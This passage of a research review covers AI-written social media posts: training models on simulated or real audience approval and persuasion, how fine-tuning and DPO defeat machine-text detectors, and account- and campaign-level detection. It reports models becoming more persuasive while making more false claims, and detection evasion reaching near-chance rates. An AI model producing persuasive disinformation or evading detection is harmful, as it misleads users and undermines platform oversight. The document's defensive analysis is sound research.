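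El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The win rate rose in all eight combinations of model, method and audience, but disinformation rose in only three. Populist language in the election task rose in all eight.

The repetition also gives an idea of how noisy the results are. Before training with either audience, Qwen's disinformation rate was 1.66 per cent in one experiment and 2.70 per cent in the other, and Llama's was 7.78 and 5.86 per cent. Llama's apparent improvement after training is hardly larger than the difference between its two starting rates. Qwen's increase with text feedback is more convincing, because its rate reached 4.79 per cent with both audiences. The 16.3 per cent increase in the promotion of harmful behaviour on social media, also reported in the abstract, amounts to about three more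 posts in 1,024.

Real people judged only the appeal of sales pitches, and they preferred the trained Llama model's pitches in 520 of 925 choices (56.2 per cent), close to the 55.9 per cent in the simulation. It is unknown whether people would also prefer the social media posts. El and Zou acknowledge that real users have outside knowledge and may penalise invented claims, while simulated readers may favour text that resembles their own style. They also report that OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected their election task as unsafe but had no comparable restriction on training for social media engagement.

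### Training on changes of mind

People can like a post without changing their minds, so approval doesn't measure influence. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured influence directly in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, with real people and on a much larger scale. In three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models tried to persuade people on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, and the effect is the difference in average agreement between those a model tried to persuade and a control group.

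The researchers tried two kinds of persuasion training on open-weight Llama models. The first was SFT on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. The second used a reward model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the participant's mind. At each turn, the language model generated at least 12 candidate replies and the reward model selected one. Like DPO, this favours some outputs over others, but it leaves the language model unchanged.

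The table also compares two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, which differ in the training OpenAI gave them after the initial stage. All changes are in percentage points.

| Comparison | Change in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Reward model chooses the replies | +2.32 | −2.22 |
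| Newer GPT-4o compared with older | +3.50 | −12.53 |

The Llama models shifted opinion by 7.3 points without persuasion training, so the reward model increased their effect by nearly a third. It made the smaller, 8-billion-parameter Llama at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. The average gain was only 0.63 points for models that companies had already trained extensively.

Surprisingly, SFT on successful conversations made no clear difference, although SFT on winning posts worked for El and Zou. One possible reason is that El and Zou's readers compared two posts about the same article, while a conversation's success also depends on the person and the issue. Some of the conversations the model was trained on may have succeeded for reasons unrelated to what the AI wrote.

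The loss of accuracy seems to be a by-product of giving people more information. Models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, and each extra claim was associated with an increase in persuasion of about 0.3 points. The reward model's choices added about one claim per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the largest Llama model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

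They also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions, personalisation and training shifted opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. With this combination, the AI made 22.5 factual claims per conversation, of which 30 per cent (about seven) were inaccurate. On average, it made 5.6 claims, of which 16 per cent (about one) were inaccurate.

These effects come from conversations averaging nine minutes with paid participants. A single 200-word message from GPT-4o, which is closer to a post but still longer than most, shifted opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model shifted it 41 per cent more. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long political discussions with an AI outside a study. A social bot whose posts people scroll past in seconds would probably have much less influence, even with the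 same training.

### What the choice of ranker changes

A record of users' behaviour gives training a fixed target. If 20 per cent of real posts are sensational, a model that writes sensational posts more often than that imitates users less accurately, and a comparison with new posts by the same users would show this. Training on an audience's approval instead rewards the model for writing more sensational posts as long as readers prefer them, however rare they are among real users. A bot trained on approval could therefore become more popular with a platform's users while becoming less like them.

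Neither users' behaviour nor an audience's approval measures accuracy, so a model trained to gain approval or influence can learn to make more of the claims that gain it, true or not. The evidence that this reduces accuracy is fairly strong for political conversations but weak for social media posts.

These studies use different models, training methods and rankers, so their results can't be compared directly. El and Zou come closest to a controlled test by using two audiences. After plain rejection fine-tuning on the same task, 3.97 per cent of Qwen's posts contained unsupported figures when the readers had been fictional characters, and 2.38 per cent when they had been demographic profiles.

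## Can readers or software recognise a single post by a fine-tuned model?

Individual posts by a fine-tuned model are much harder for software and people to recognise than those by an unmodified assistant. The most detailed evidence comes from Dawkins and colleagues, who collected 1,000 human tweets on each of eleven topics that an astroturfing campaign might target, such as abortion, Brexit and the war in Ukraine. They took all the human tweets from before March 2022 so that few could be machine-written, and generated 505,159 tweets for comparison.

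The researchers used GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini and two small Llama models. Each model paraphrased human tweets, wrote variations on them, and wrote new tweets from a short description of a topic and an opinion. They then fine-tuned each model on a smaller and on a larger set of unrelated tweets from 2019, and had the fine-tuned versions write tweets from the same descriptions.

### The habits that fine-tuning removed

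The table compares GPT-4o's tweets with human ones on the same scale as before, from −1 to +1. A positive number means GPT-4o's tweets had more of the feature.

| Feature | Unmodified GPT-4o | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Emojis | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Length | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Contractions | 0.39 | −0.02 |
| Adverbs | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Mentions of other users | −0.47 | 0.11 |
| Links | −0.38 | −0.07 |
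| Hashtags | 0.26 | −0.29 |
| Capital letters | −0.15 | −0.18 |

Adding 1 to one of these numbers and dividing by 2 converts it to an AUROC. Counting emojis would therefore separate the unmodified model's tweets from human ones with an AUROC of 0.96, but the fine-tuned model's with only about 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Hashtags are an exception, because the model used too many before fine-tuning and too few afterwards. This may partly reflect how the human tweets were collected, since those on several topics came from searches for particular hashtags.

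Fine-tuning also restored swearing, which assistants mostly avoid. About 3.5 per cent of the human tweets contained a swear word, and the rate was similar for the fine-tuned models, even though their training tweets had passed OpenAI's moderation filters.

### How detectors use token probabilities

Seven of the eight detection methods in the main comparison rely on token probabilities. The simplest runs a post through a language model, called the measurement model, and averages the log-probabilities of the post's tokens. This average is the supervised fine-tuning loss per token with its sign reversed.

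A language model writes by sampling from its own probabilities, so it tends to assign higher probabilities to its own text than to human text. If tokens typically have a probability of 0.3 in a machine post and 0.15 in a human post (invented numbers), the log-probability scores are −1.20 and −1.90, and a cut-off of −1.5 separates the two posts.

Some refinements of this idea measure how high each token ranks among the model's predictions, or how uncertain those predictions are. Fast-DetectGPT compares the post's log-probability with that of other tokens the model could have chosen in the same places. Binoculars uses two models, and divides how improbable the text is under one model by how improbable the other model's predictions are under the first. This stops a text from seeming human just because its subject is unusual.

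The eighth method is a classifier, a small language model trained on labelled examples of human and machine text. It needs no access to the generator's probabilities, but it needs examples of what the generator writes.

Fine-tuning makes both approaches less reliable. It moves the generator's probabilities towards the way a platform's users write, while the model an outsider uses for measurement keeps the original probabilities. An unmodified model may assign the same probability to "late again. of course" whether a nurse or a fine-tuned bot wrote it.

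### From 99.9 to 71.6 per cent

Dawkins and colleagues first tested the detectors under conditions that favoured them. They trained the classifier on tweets by the model it had to recognise, and the probability methods used that model for their measurements wherever its parameters were available. The researchers also tested detectors with no information about the generator, as a platform might have to use them. The table gives accuracy on equal numbers of human and machine tweets, using the model versions fine-tuned on the larger set. GPTZero is a commercial detector.

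| Generator | Trained classifier: unmodified | Trained classifier: fine-tuned | GPTZero: unmodified | GPTZero: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 99.0% | 83.8% | 82.2% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.2% | 80.3% | 91.2% | 49.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.7% | 74.1% | 97.1% | 49.9% |
| GPT-4o | 99.9% | 71.6% | 94.5% | 49.4% |

GPTZero was good at detecting posts by unmodified models but did no better than guessing once the models were fine-tuned. None of the other ready-made detectors exceeded 61 per cent accuracy on any fine-tuned model. An older OpenAI detector was right only 38 per cent of the time when distinguishing unmodified GPT-4o's tweets from human ones, so it must have labelled human tweets as machine-written more often than it did GPT-4o's.

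Even with full access to the generator, the simple log-probability score fell from 92.8 to 65.3 per cent accuracy for the larger Llama model.

These figures cover only wording, hashtags and emojis. The researchers removed mentions and links from all the tweets because the fine-tuned models did not use them realistically, and leaving them in made detection significantly easier. A platform can see whom a post mentions and where its links lead, so it has evidence that these tests left out.

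### Training a detector on a similar model

A platform is unlikely to have the operator's model, but it could fine-tune one of its own and train a detector on the output. Dawkins and colleagues tested how well this works. The table shows how accurately the detector recognised tweets by GPT-4o fine-tuned on the larger set, for each model used to generate the detector's training examples.

| Source of the classifier's training examples | Accuracy |
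|---|---|
| The same fine-tuned GPT-4o | 71.9% |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on the smaller set | 69.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on the larger set | 68.4% |
| Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on the larger set | 67.0% |
| Unmodified GPT-4o | 50.5% |

The researchers conclude that detection isn't feasible with these methods while the exact generator is private. No substitute for it brought detection accuracy close to the level reached for the unmodified model. For the smallest Llama model, using examples from a closely related model lowered accuracy from 86.4 to 78.2 per cent.

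The table also shows that examples from any of these fine-tuned models were far more useful to defenders than examples from unmodified GPT-4o, which taught the classifier almost nothing about the fine-tuned version. But the test was easy because all the fine-tuned models had learned from the same collection of tweets. A real operator's model would probably differ more from the platform's.

The probability methods did worse. On posts from the larger Llama model, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.796 when it measured probabilities with the generator itself, 0.672 with the version fine-tuned on the smaller set, and 0.689 with the unmodified Llama. For fine-tuned GPT-4o, whose parameters are not public, no measurement model gave an AUROC above 0.56.

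Detectors trained on posts generated one way also perform much worse on posts generated another way. Trokhymovych and colleagues tested a classifier trained on paraphrased social media posts. Its AUROC was 0.974 on posts of that kind but 0.700 on posts by models imitating particular users.

### Why short posts give detectors little to work with

One predictable word is weak evidence that a machine wrote a post, because people use predictable words too. The evidence becomes convincing only when it adds up over many tokens. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, derive how many tokens a detector needs if its score is an average over tokens:

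n = (1/ρ) · ((z₀σ₀ + z₁σ₁) / (μ₁ − μ₀))²

Here μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for human tokens, and μ₁ and σ₁ are those for machine tokens. The values z₀ and z₁ depend on how many false alarms and misses the user will accept. The factor ρ is at most 1 and accounts for the dependence between neighbouring tokens.

In the paper's simulation, the difference between machine and human tokens is 0.25, both standard deviations are 1 and ρ is about 0.54. The detector then needs 298 tokens to catch 80 per cent of machine texts (z₁ = 0.84) while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of human ones (z₀ = 2.33). Halving the difference quadruples the requirement to about 1,200 tokens. Fine-tuning reduces the difference per token without making posts longer, and the human tweets in the study by Dawkins and colleagues averaged about 140 characters, or roughly 35 tokens.

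Janga and Zhan also tested real detectors on encyclopaedia articles, news and product reviews. The cut-offs they used wrongly flagged about 5 per cent of human passages at each length. The machine passages came from prompted models, and the table shows the share that each detector caught.

| Detector | 10 tokens | 50 tokens | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 3.7% | 9.7% | 36.3% |
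| Binoculars | 10.5% | 21.6% | 59.1% |

With ten tokens, the average log-probability is useless, since it flags machine passages no more often than human ones.

A cut-off that suits long texts can also fail badly on short ones. When Janga and Zhan chose the cut-off for Binoculars on passages of 200 tokens, the detector wrongly flagged 29.4 per cent of human passages of ten tokens. An average over fewer tokens varies more, so more human texts land beyond the cut-off by chance. *Detecting AI-Generated Text*, a 2024 review, warns of a related mistake in trained detectors, which tend to take longer human texts for machine-written ones if their developers don't control for length in the training data.

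Classifiers detect short posts much better when trained on suitable examples. The best classifier from Trokhymovych and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.92 on posts of up to 50 characters and 0.99 on posts over 150. The prompted models that wrote the test posts had also supplied the training data, so these results were close to a best case.

### Can people do better?

To test whether fine-tuning leaves oddities that readers notice but software misses, Dawkins and colleagues recruited 250 people online. Each person labelled 30 tweets on five of the topics as human or machine-written. For 130 participants, the machine tweets came from unmodified GPT-4o, and for the other 120 they came from the fine-tuned version.

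Two of the 30 tweets were checks that any attentive reader should have got right, including one that began "As an AI assistant". The researchers excluded the 94 people who got at least one wrong. The remaining participants were right 61.2 per cent of the time in the test with the unmodified model and 53.9 per cent in the test with the fine-tuned one.

The second result is even weaker than it looks. Excluding the checks, each person saw 15 human tweets and 13 machine-generated ones, so someone who labelled every tweet human would have scored 53.6 per cent.

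Participants said they looked for formal or neutral language, correct grammar, generic content and too many emojis and hashtags. These clues helped them recognise posts by unmodified GPT-4o but misled them about posts by the fine-tuned version, which no longer had most of these features.

Other tests with readers gave similar results, with accuracy of 55 per cent for EvoBot and 56 per cent for the best model fine-tuned on BluePrint. Seeing a whole discussion doesn't necessarily help. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed 203 people real Reddit discussions beside generated ones. Participants picked the real discussion 66 per cent of the time when GPT-4o had written the other and 56 per cent when Llama 3 70B had. Neither model was fine-tuned on Reddit. Longer discussions were not reliably easier to judge.

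Some readers may be better than these averages suggest. Bouleimen and colleagues looked at the comments of 58 participants who were right at least 80 per cent of the time. About half mentioned tone, such as a lack of sarcasm or humour. But each person judged only about six pairs, so some of the 58 were probably lucky. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports a similar problem with news articles, where 1,054 participants could not reliably distinguish human from machine writing.

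### Most of the flagged posts would be human

A detector with an accuracy of 71.6 per cent would be unworkable on a platform where most posts are human. Suppose 1 per cent of a million posts are machine-written and the detector is equally accurate on both kinds. It correctly flags 7,160 of the 10,000 machine-written posts, but also wrongly flags 281,160 (28.4 per cent) of the 990,000 human ones. Only about 2.5 per cent of the flagged posts are machine-written.

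In general, if p is the share of posts that are machine-written, t the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of human posts that it wrongly flags, then

share of flagged posts that are machine-written = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

A platform can choose a stricter cut-off to reduce false alarms, but then it misses more bots. With a cut-off that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of human tweets, the best detector in the study by Dawkins and colleagues still caught every tweet by unmodified GPT-4o, but only 12.9 per cent of those by the fine-tuned version. The table applies these rates to the same million posts.

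| Detector and generator | Machine posts flagged | Human posts flagged | Machine-written share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71.6% right on each kind, fine-tuned GPT-4o | 7,160 | 281,160 | 2.5% |
| Strict cut-off, fine-tuned GPT-4o | 1,294 | 9,900 | 11.6% |
| Strict cut-off, unmodified GPT-4o | 10,000 | 9,900 | 50.3% |

Even the detector that catches every machine-written post is wrong about half of the posts it flags. A detector that catches 12.9 per cent of the fine-tuned model's posts could wrongly flag only about 0.13 per cent of human posts for half of its flags to be correct. These figures also assume that the platform has examples from the operator's own model. At the strict cut-off, no ready-made detector caught more than 5 per cent of any fine-tuned model's tweets.

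False alarms are more common for some kinds of human writing than for others. When Janga and Zhan used one cut-off for all human passages of 50 tokens, the log-probability score wrongly flagged 13.2 per cent of those from Wikipedia and 0.8 per cent of those from news articles. They also cite earlier findings that several detectors tend to flag people who write English as a second language. Trokhymovych and colleagues say that nobody should use their detectors to ban accounts automatically. That seems right given these error rates, and a flag on one post is at most a reason to look more closely at the account.

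### The differences that remain

Pagan and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, reporting that language models' output remains "clearly distinguishable from human text" even after extensive adjustment. Their "computational Turing test" replaces human judges with a trained classifier, and adds measures of meaning, style and subject to show how the two kinds of text differ.

When the models had only a description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85 per cent of the time for all nine models on X, Bluesky and Reddit. When the researchers applied their best combinations of techniques, which for some models included fine-tuning, the classifier was still right about 70 to 80 per cent of the time. It was least accurate on X.

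Emotional tone was the most persistent difference. Each reply's automated toxicity score remained among the classifier's most useful clues, and on X and Reddit it became more important after the adjustments. The use of positive language still differed on X and Bluesky for some models, as did negative language on Reddit. Other differences mostly disappeared. On X, hashtags and emojis became less useful, and average word length became the best clue.

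Differences in form and subject between the models' replies and the human messages may account for some of the classifier's accuracy. The models had to reply in one sentence, and the human messages were a random sample, not answers to the same posts.

Results with newer models are similar. Münker and colleagues trained a classifier to sort replies from X into three groups: human, prompted Qwen3 and fine-tuned Qwen3. In English, its F1 was 0.80 for prompted replies and 0.64 for fine-tuned ones. In German, the scores were 0.83 and 0.69. Fine-tuned replies were harder to identify, but the classifier still did much better than random guessing.

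Trokhymovych and colleagues prompted a much larger Qwen3 model without fine-tuning it. Their best classifier recognised its posts with an AUROC of 0.961, but Binoculars scored only 0.607. Both detectors did better against a smaller model from Google. Dawkins and colleagues also found the larger model in each family harder to detect after fine-tuning, but Pagan and colleagues compared two Llama models and found the larger one no harder to detect. None of these studies fine-tuned a model as capable as the best ones of late 2026, so their figures may overstate how easy it would be to recognise such a model's posts.

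### How both results can hold

The two main studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Pagan and colleagues trained their classifier on output from the same models it was tested on. In the equivalent test, Dawkins and colleagues found an accuracy of 71.6 per cent for fine-tuned GPT-4o, within the 70 to 80 per cent range that Pagan and colleagues report. The near-chance results come from detectors that were not trained on the generator's output, a case Pagan and colleagues did not test.

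An accuracy of 71.6 per cent even sets a minimum for how different the tweets must be. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two sources give to any set of posts. It is 0 if the sources write identically and 1 if they never write the same thing. With equal numbers of human and machine posts,

best possible accuracy = (1 + TV) / 2

so an accuracy of 71.6 per cent requires a TV of at least 0.43. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) proves a similar limit for AUROC, which can exceed 0.9 only if TV is above about 0.5. Fine-tuned GPT-4o was therefore still some way from writing as people do. A detector needs suitable training examples to find the difference, though, and even the best possible detector would make many mistakes about single posts.

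A small difference between a model's posts and human ones can be obvious in a large sample but almost useless for judging a single post. Suppose 30 per cent of a model's posts are cheerful, compared with 20 per cent of human posts. A researcher with thousands of posts from each source would almost certainly notice the difference. But given equal numbers of human and machine posts, labelling the cheerful ones as machine-written and the rest as human would be right only (30 + 80) / 2 = 55 per cent of the time. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that the best possible detector improves rapidly as it gets more text from the same source, unless that source writes exactly as people do. Platforms therefore have a reason to judge an account by many posts together.

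## Can whole accounts and campaigns still be recognised?

An account can reveal a consistent way of writing. In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026) tested whether a model's style survives when developers use DPO to make its text harder to detect. They had three open-weight assistant models write pairs of replies to Reddit comments, then trained each model to prefer the reply that a detector rated more human. This resembles EvoBot's training, but the detector stayed the same and the models had no earlier SFT on users' posts.

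The table gives each detector's average AUROC on the three models' replies:

| Detector | Before DPO | After DPO against Fast-DetectGPT | After DPO against the style detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Binoculars | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Meaning detector | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Style detector | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

An AUROC of 0.35 is worse than guessing, so Fast-DetectGPT now usually rated the models' replies as more human than people's. Binoculars declined just as much, although the training didn't target it, probably because it also relies on token probabilities. The style detector's AUROC fell by only 0.01, even when the training targeted it.

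The style detector uses a neural network trained to give similar numerical descriptions to texts by the same author, whatever their subject. It compares new text with examples of machine writing, which in this test were 100 examples from the original model, before DPO. The token-probability detectors had no examples. Rivera Soto and colleagues chose this setup to find out whether the original style survived training. The meaning detector had the same 100 examples and did much worse, so the examples alone can't explain the style detector's better result.

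They argue that people write in many different ways, so training a model to sound less like a machine doesn't make it write like any particular person. In one example, DPO made the wording of a reply about *Game of Thrones* less predictable, as human wording tends to be, but the reply still ended with "A testament to George R.R. Martin's captivating narrative."

The researchers also averaged each detector's scores over several texts. Text from a model trained against Fast-DetectGPT became detectable with just five samples. Their stronger method defeated style detection on single texts, but human and machine writing became distinguishable again in larger samples.

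It is less certain that the style detector would recognise a social bot fine-tuned on users' posts. The models in the DPO test started with an assistant's style, and SFT removes much of that style. Dawkins and colleagues found that examples from unmodified GPT-4o barely helped a classifier recognise the fine-tuned version. Rivera Soto and colleagues gave the style detector examples from a different model from the one it had to detect. It scored 0.75 to 0.91 on a form of AUROC that considers only false-alarm rates up to 1 per cent, compared with 0.81 to 0.92 with examples from the right model. But these were all assistant models, which share many habits.

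### Why fifty posts are better than one

Averaging helps because chance variation between posts partly cancels out, while a consistent difference between human and machine writing remains. Suppose a detector's scores for human and machine posts follow bell curves of equal width, and the machine average is higher by d standard deviations. If the posts are independent, the AUROC for the mean score of n posts is

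AUROC = Φ(d · √n / √2)

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. With d = 0.3, a single post gives an AUROC of Φ(0.21) = 0.58, which is barely better than guessing. The mean of fifty posts gives Φ(1.5) = 0.93.

Posts by the same account are not independent, however. Someone who writes formally will tend to get a high score on every post, and their fiftieth post says little that the first ten didn't. If the scores of any two posts by the same account have a correlation of ρ, then n posts are worth only n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. The table shows the effect of a modest correlation:

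| Posts | AUROC if independent | AUROC if ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 50 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| 200 | over 0.99 | 0.74 |

With a correlation (ρ) of 0.1, even an unlimited number of posts provides only as much information as ten independent ones, and AUROC can't exceed 0.75. More posts show more precisely how an account writes, but some people write in ways that the detector associates with machines. The limit depends on the detector as well as the accounts. A detector that measures a feature of the model's writing that people rarely share will have a larger d, a smaller ρ or both.

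Pooling is also weaker when a person writes some of an account's posts. If half the posts are human, the average difference falls from 0.3 to 0.15, and pooling fifty independent posts gives an AUROC of about 0.77. New accounts and people who seldom post don't have fifty posts to pool.

In practice the gain can still be large, as it was when Trokhymovych and colleagues averaged scores over the ChatGPT accounts on Twitter. However, that botnet used prompting, and as far as anyone knows, its model wasn't trained on users' posts.

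### What an account reveals besides its text

Platforms can also use information besides wording, such as an account's creation date, profile, and ratio of followers to accounts followed. The account may post at unusually regular intervals or only repost. Its place in the follower network is also informative, because bots may follow one another or attract few ordinary users as followers.

Wang and colleagues' detector, TRACE-Bot, uses an account's profile, behaviour and tweets. It represents the account's history as a string of letters, with O for an original post, R for a repost and P for a reply, and then compresses the string. A repetitive history such as OOOOOOOO compresses to a smaller size than an irregular one such as OPRROPOR, so the compressed size is a measure of how mechanical the behaviour is. TRACE-Bot also runs two detectors of machine-written text on each tweet and summarises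 the scores for the account. GPT-2, an older language model, converts the profile text into numbers, and a small neural network combines all this information.

The researchers tested it on two datasets. Fox8-23 contains the 1,140 ChatGPT accounts that Yang and Menczer found and an equal number of human accounts. BotSim-24 contains bots from a simulation in which language-model agents interact on Reddit. TRACE-Bot's accuracy was 98.46 per cent on Fox8-23 and 97.50 per cent on BotSim-24, but the results with some of the data removed are more revealing:

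| Data available to TRACE-Bot | Fox8-23 | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Profile, behaviour and tweets | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Behaviour and tweets | 92.8% | 78.3% |
| Behaviour only | 88.2% | 55.0% |
| Tweets only | 82.2% | 79.5% |

Profile data alone did as well as the whole system on one dataset and better on the other. This may reflect how the datasets were built more than how bots behave. The human accounts in Fox8-23 come from collections that researchers made between 2017 and 2019, while the bots were active in 2023. The profile data include each account's creation date, so a detector could score well just by separating older accounts from newer ones. In BotSim-24, the detector could have learned how the simulation fills in profiles.

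The test on Fox8-23 was also small. The published rates imply that TRACE-Bot missed 3 of 228 bots and wrongly flagged 4 of 228 people. The next-best detector made only two more mistakes. Even with the same error rates on a real platform, about 86 per cent of flagged accounts would be bots if one account in ten were a bot, and about 36 per cent if one in a hundred were.

*BotDMM* (Duan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for a harder task, sorting accounts into people, older kinds of bot and bots that use language models. The detector has one channel for content and one for the follower network, and it tracks how both change over an account's life. Besides a tweet's words, it uses a diagram of the meaning that shows who did what to whom. Two sentences with different wording can have nearly the same diagram, and the researchers expected language models to structure meaning slightly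 differently from people.

BotDMM's accuracy on this task was 88.33 per cent, compared with about 44 per cent for labelling every account human. Removing the meaning diagrams lowered accuracy to 86.48 per cent. Removing either the content channel or the network channel lowered it by only about one point from the full system's score, so these two channels seem to supply much of the same information. On BotSim-24, which has only people and language-model bots, BotDMM's accuracy was 95.42 per cent.

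To make the language-model bots for the three-way test, Duan and colleagues took 3,000 older bots from TwiBot-20 and replaced their tweets and profile descriptions with text from Chirper.ai, a social network whose users are all language-model characters. They also used software to rearrange follow links as such a bot might, but kept the older bots' follower counts and other figures. A detector could therefore recognise these accounts by Chirper.ai's typical style, or by a mismatch between the new text and the old account.

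Neither system tests the actual timing of an account's activity. TRACE-Bot records the order of an account's actions but not the time between them. BotDMM assumes that each list of tweets and neighbours is in chronological order and divides it into equal parts.

The scores on BotSim-24 are not comparable either. Wang and colleagues report that the dataset has 1,000 people and 1,906 bots, while Duan and colleagues report 1,907 people and 1,000 bots, so at least one paper has swapped the groups. An earlier detector, BotMoE, was right 66 per cent of the time on this dataset in one paper and 90 per cent in the other. The two-point difference between TRACE-Bot and BotDMM is negligible compared with that 24-point gap.

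None of the bots in these tests is known to have used a model fine-tuned on a platform's posts. They were ChatGPT accounts, characters from Chirper.ai and agents in a simulation. Fine-tuning would probably make the text less useful to both detectors, but not the account's age or its place in the follower network, on which EvoBot's improved detector relied heavily. But Duan and colleagues warn that bots in research can also imitate the structure of human networks. A better test would put posts by a fine-tuned model into accounts that match the human ones in age and period.

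### Looking for the campaign

An influence operation usually needs many accounts to spread the same message, which can expose it even if each account looks normal. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (2022) found similar patterns of coordination in astroturfing campaigns from several continents. The paper attributes this to motive, since people paid to post, unlike members of a real grassroots movement, have little reason to spend time inventing distinct personas or behaving differently on each account. Language models weaken this explanation because software can now produce that variety with little effort. The paper's other argument, that every campaign has to coordinate its messages, still applies.

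Researchers can find copied messages by converting posts into numerical representations of their meaning, linking very similar posts and looking for densely linked groups. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* used this method to identify 14,213 tweets from copied-text campaigns under #StopTheSteal, a hashtag about the 2020 US election, and 11,905 under #Plandemic, about the coronavirus.

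Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, tested such methods on campaigns by language models. They collected about a million messages from 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging service where channels broadcast to subscribers. The channels covered the conflicts between Israel and Gaza and between Israel and Iran in 2025. They then added invented campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 channels, which mixed fictional claims with ordinary-looking posts. Because they had created the campaigns, they knew exactly which channels took part, which is rarely possible with real operations.

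Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting each worked only on campaigns that had the feature they looked for. A detector that compared meaning across languages found every campaign that repeated its message often, with an AUROC of 1.00, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. This is encouraging because a campaign's posts still have to make the same point when fine-tuning changes how they sound. However, the researchers used a prompted model, so they did not directly test whether the result holds for fine-tuned bots.

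Quieter campaigns were much harder to find. For two of them, the meaning detector still had AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.87, but the ten channels it ranked as most suspicious included on average only one campaign channel in the first case and fewer than one in the second. Most of the ten were legitimate channels, because some real channels were more alike than the campaign's were.

Catching 80 per cent of the channels in the quietest campaign meant wrongly flagging 16.6 per cent of the real ones, and these errors fell very unevenly:

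| Real channels, by perspective or type | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Alternative geopolitical commentary | 30% |
| Aggregators of open-source intelligence | 29% |
| Aligned with Iran and its allies | 27% |
| Pro-Russian | 16% |
| Palestinian and Arab | 2% |
| Israeli | 0% |

Channels that relay the same agencies or echo each other look coordinated to this kind of detector. The pattern also depends on the method. During the war between Israel and Iran, a detector that compared wording instead of meaning flagged 8 per cent of Palestinian and Arab channels and 62.5 per cent of Israeli ones, though that was only five of eight channels. Antonakaki and Ioannidis recommend checking these detectors' errors separately for each community, which seems essential where a flag could lead to a suspension.

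The campaigns also ran inside a simulated version of Telegram, where language models wrote the other channels' posts as well. Every detector failed there. The simulated channels were about 40 times more similar to one another in meaning than the real ones, so a campaign no longer stood out. Campaign channels also posted more ordinary material in the simulation, which may have contributed. A detector's score in a simulated society can therefore be misleading, and real campaigns could become harder to find if ordinary users let language models write more of their posts.

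Some of the simulated channels repeated a campaign's claims after seeing them, and the meaning detector wrongly flagged several of those channels. Antonakaki and Ioannidis conclude that separating a campaign from the people it has persuaded will require other evidence, such as each account's history and who influenced whom.

### Adding up unreliable scores

A platform can also look for an unusual concentration of machine-written posts. Grimme, Pohl and colleagues (2023) found in *Lost in Transformation* that this can reveal a campaign even when the classifier is unreliable on single posts, if a lot of artificial content appears at the same time.

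Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 5 per cent of human posts and catches only 40 per cent of machine-written ones. In an hour with 1,100 human posts on a topic, it would flag about 55, with a standard deviation of about 7. If a campaign wrote 100 of those 1,100 posts instead, it would flag about 50 human posts and 40 machine-written ones. That total of 90 is nearly five standard deviations above the usual 55, so the campaign is obvious even though most of the flagged posts are human.

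*Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026), published in PLOS ONE in November, develops this approach. It groups the scores of single posts by user, time and topic to find what Grimme calls micro-campaigns. For a controlled test, Grimme generated messages with GPT and placed them in real streams of posts. A classifier based on RoBERTa, a small language model, was the best at recognising single messages, and grouping its scores revealed clear patterns of the artificial campaigns.

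Grimme then applied the method to posts about the 2024 US presidential election and found increasing amounts of AI-generated content, along with coordinated activity across users, periods and emerging topics. This is weaker evidence than the controlled test, because nobody knows which of the real posts were machine-written. A rise in flagged posts could also come from people changing topics. In the example above, 1,100 human posts on a topic where the classifier's false-alarm rate was 9 per cent would produce 99 flags, more than the campaign did. Janga and Zhan found large differences of this kind between human passages from Wikipedia and the news.

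Fine-tuning would also weaken this method, because the classifier catches a smaller share of fine-tuned models' posts. The strict cut-off in Dawkins and colleagues' study caught 12.9 per cent of fine-tuned GPT-4o's tweets and flagged 1 per cent of human ones. At those rates, 1,100 human posts in an hour would produce about 11 flags, and replacing 100 of them with machine-written posts would raise the number to about 23. That rise would still be noticeable, since the standard deviation is just over 3, but a campaign with only 10 posts in that hour would add about one flag. Grouping posts by user as well as by hour might help, because a small campaign could be easier to see in several weeks of posts from the same accounts.

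### Watermarks need the operator's cooperation

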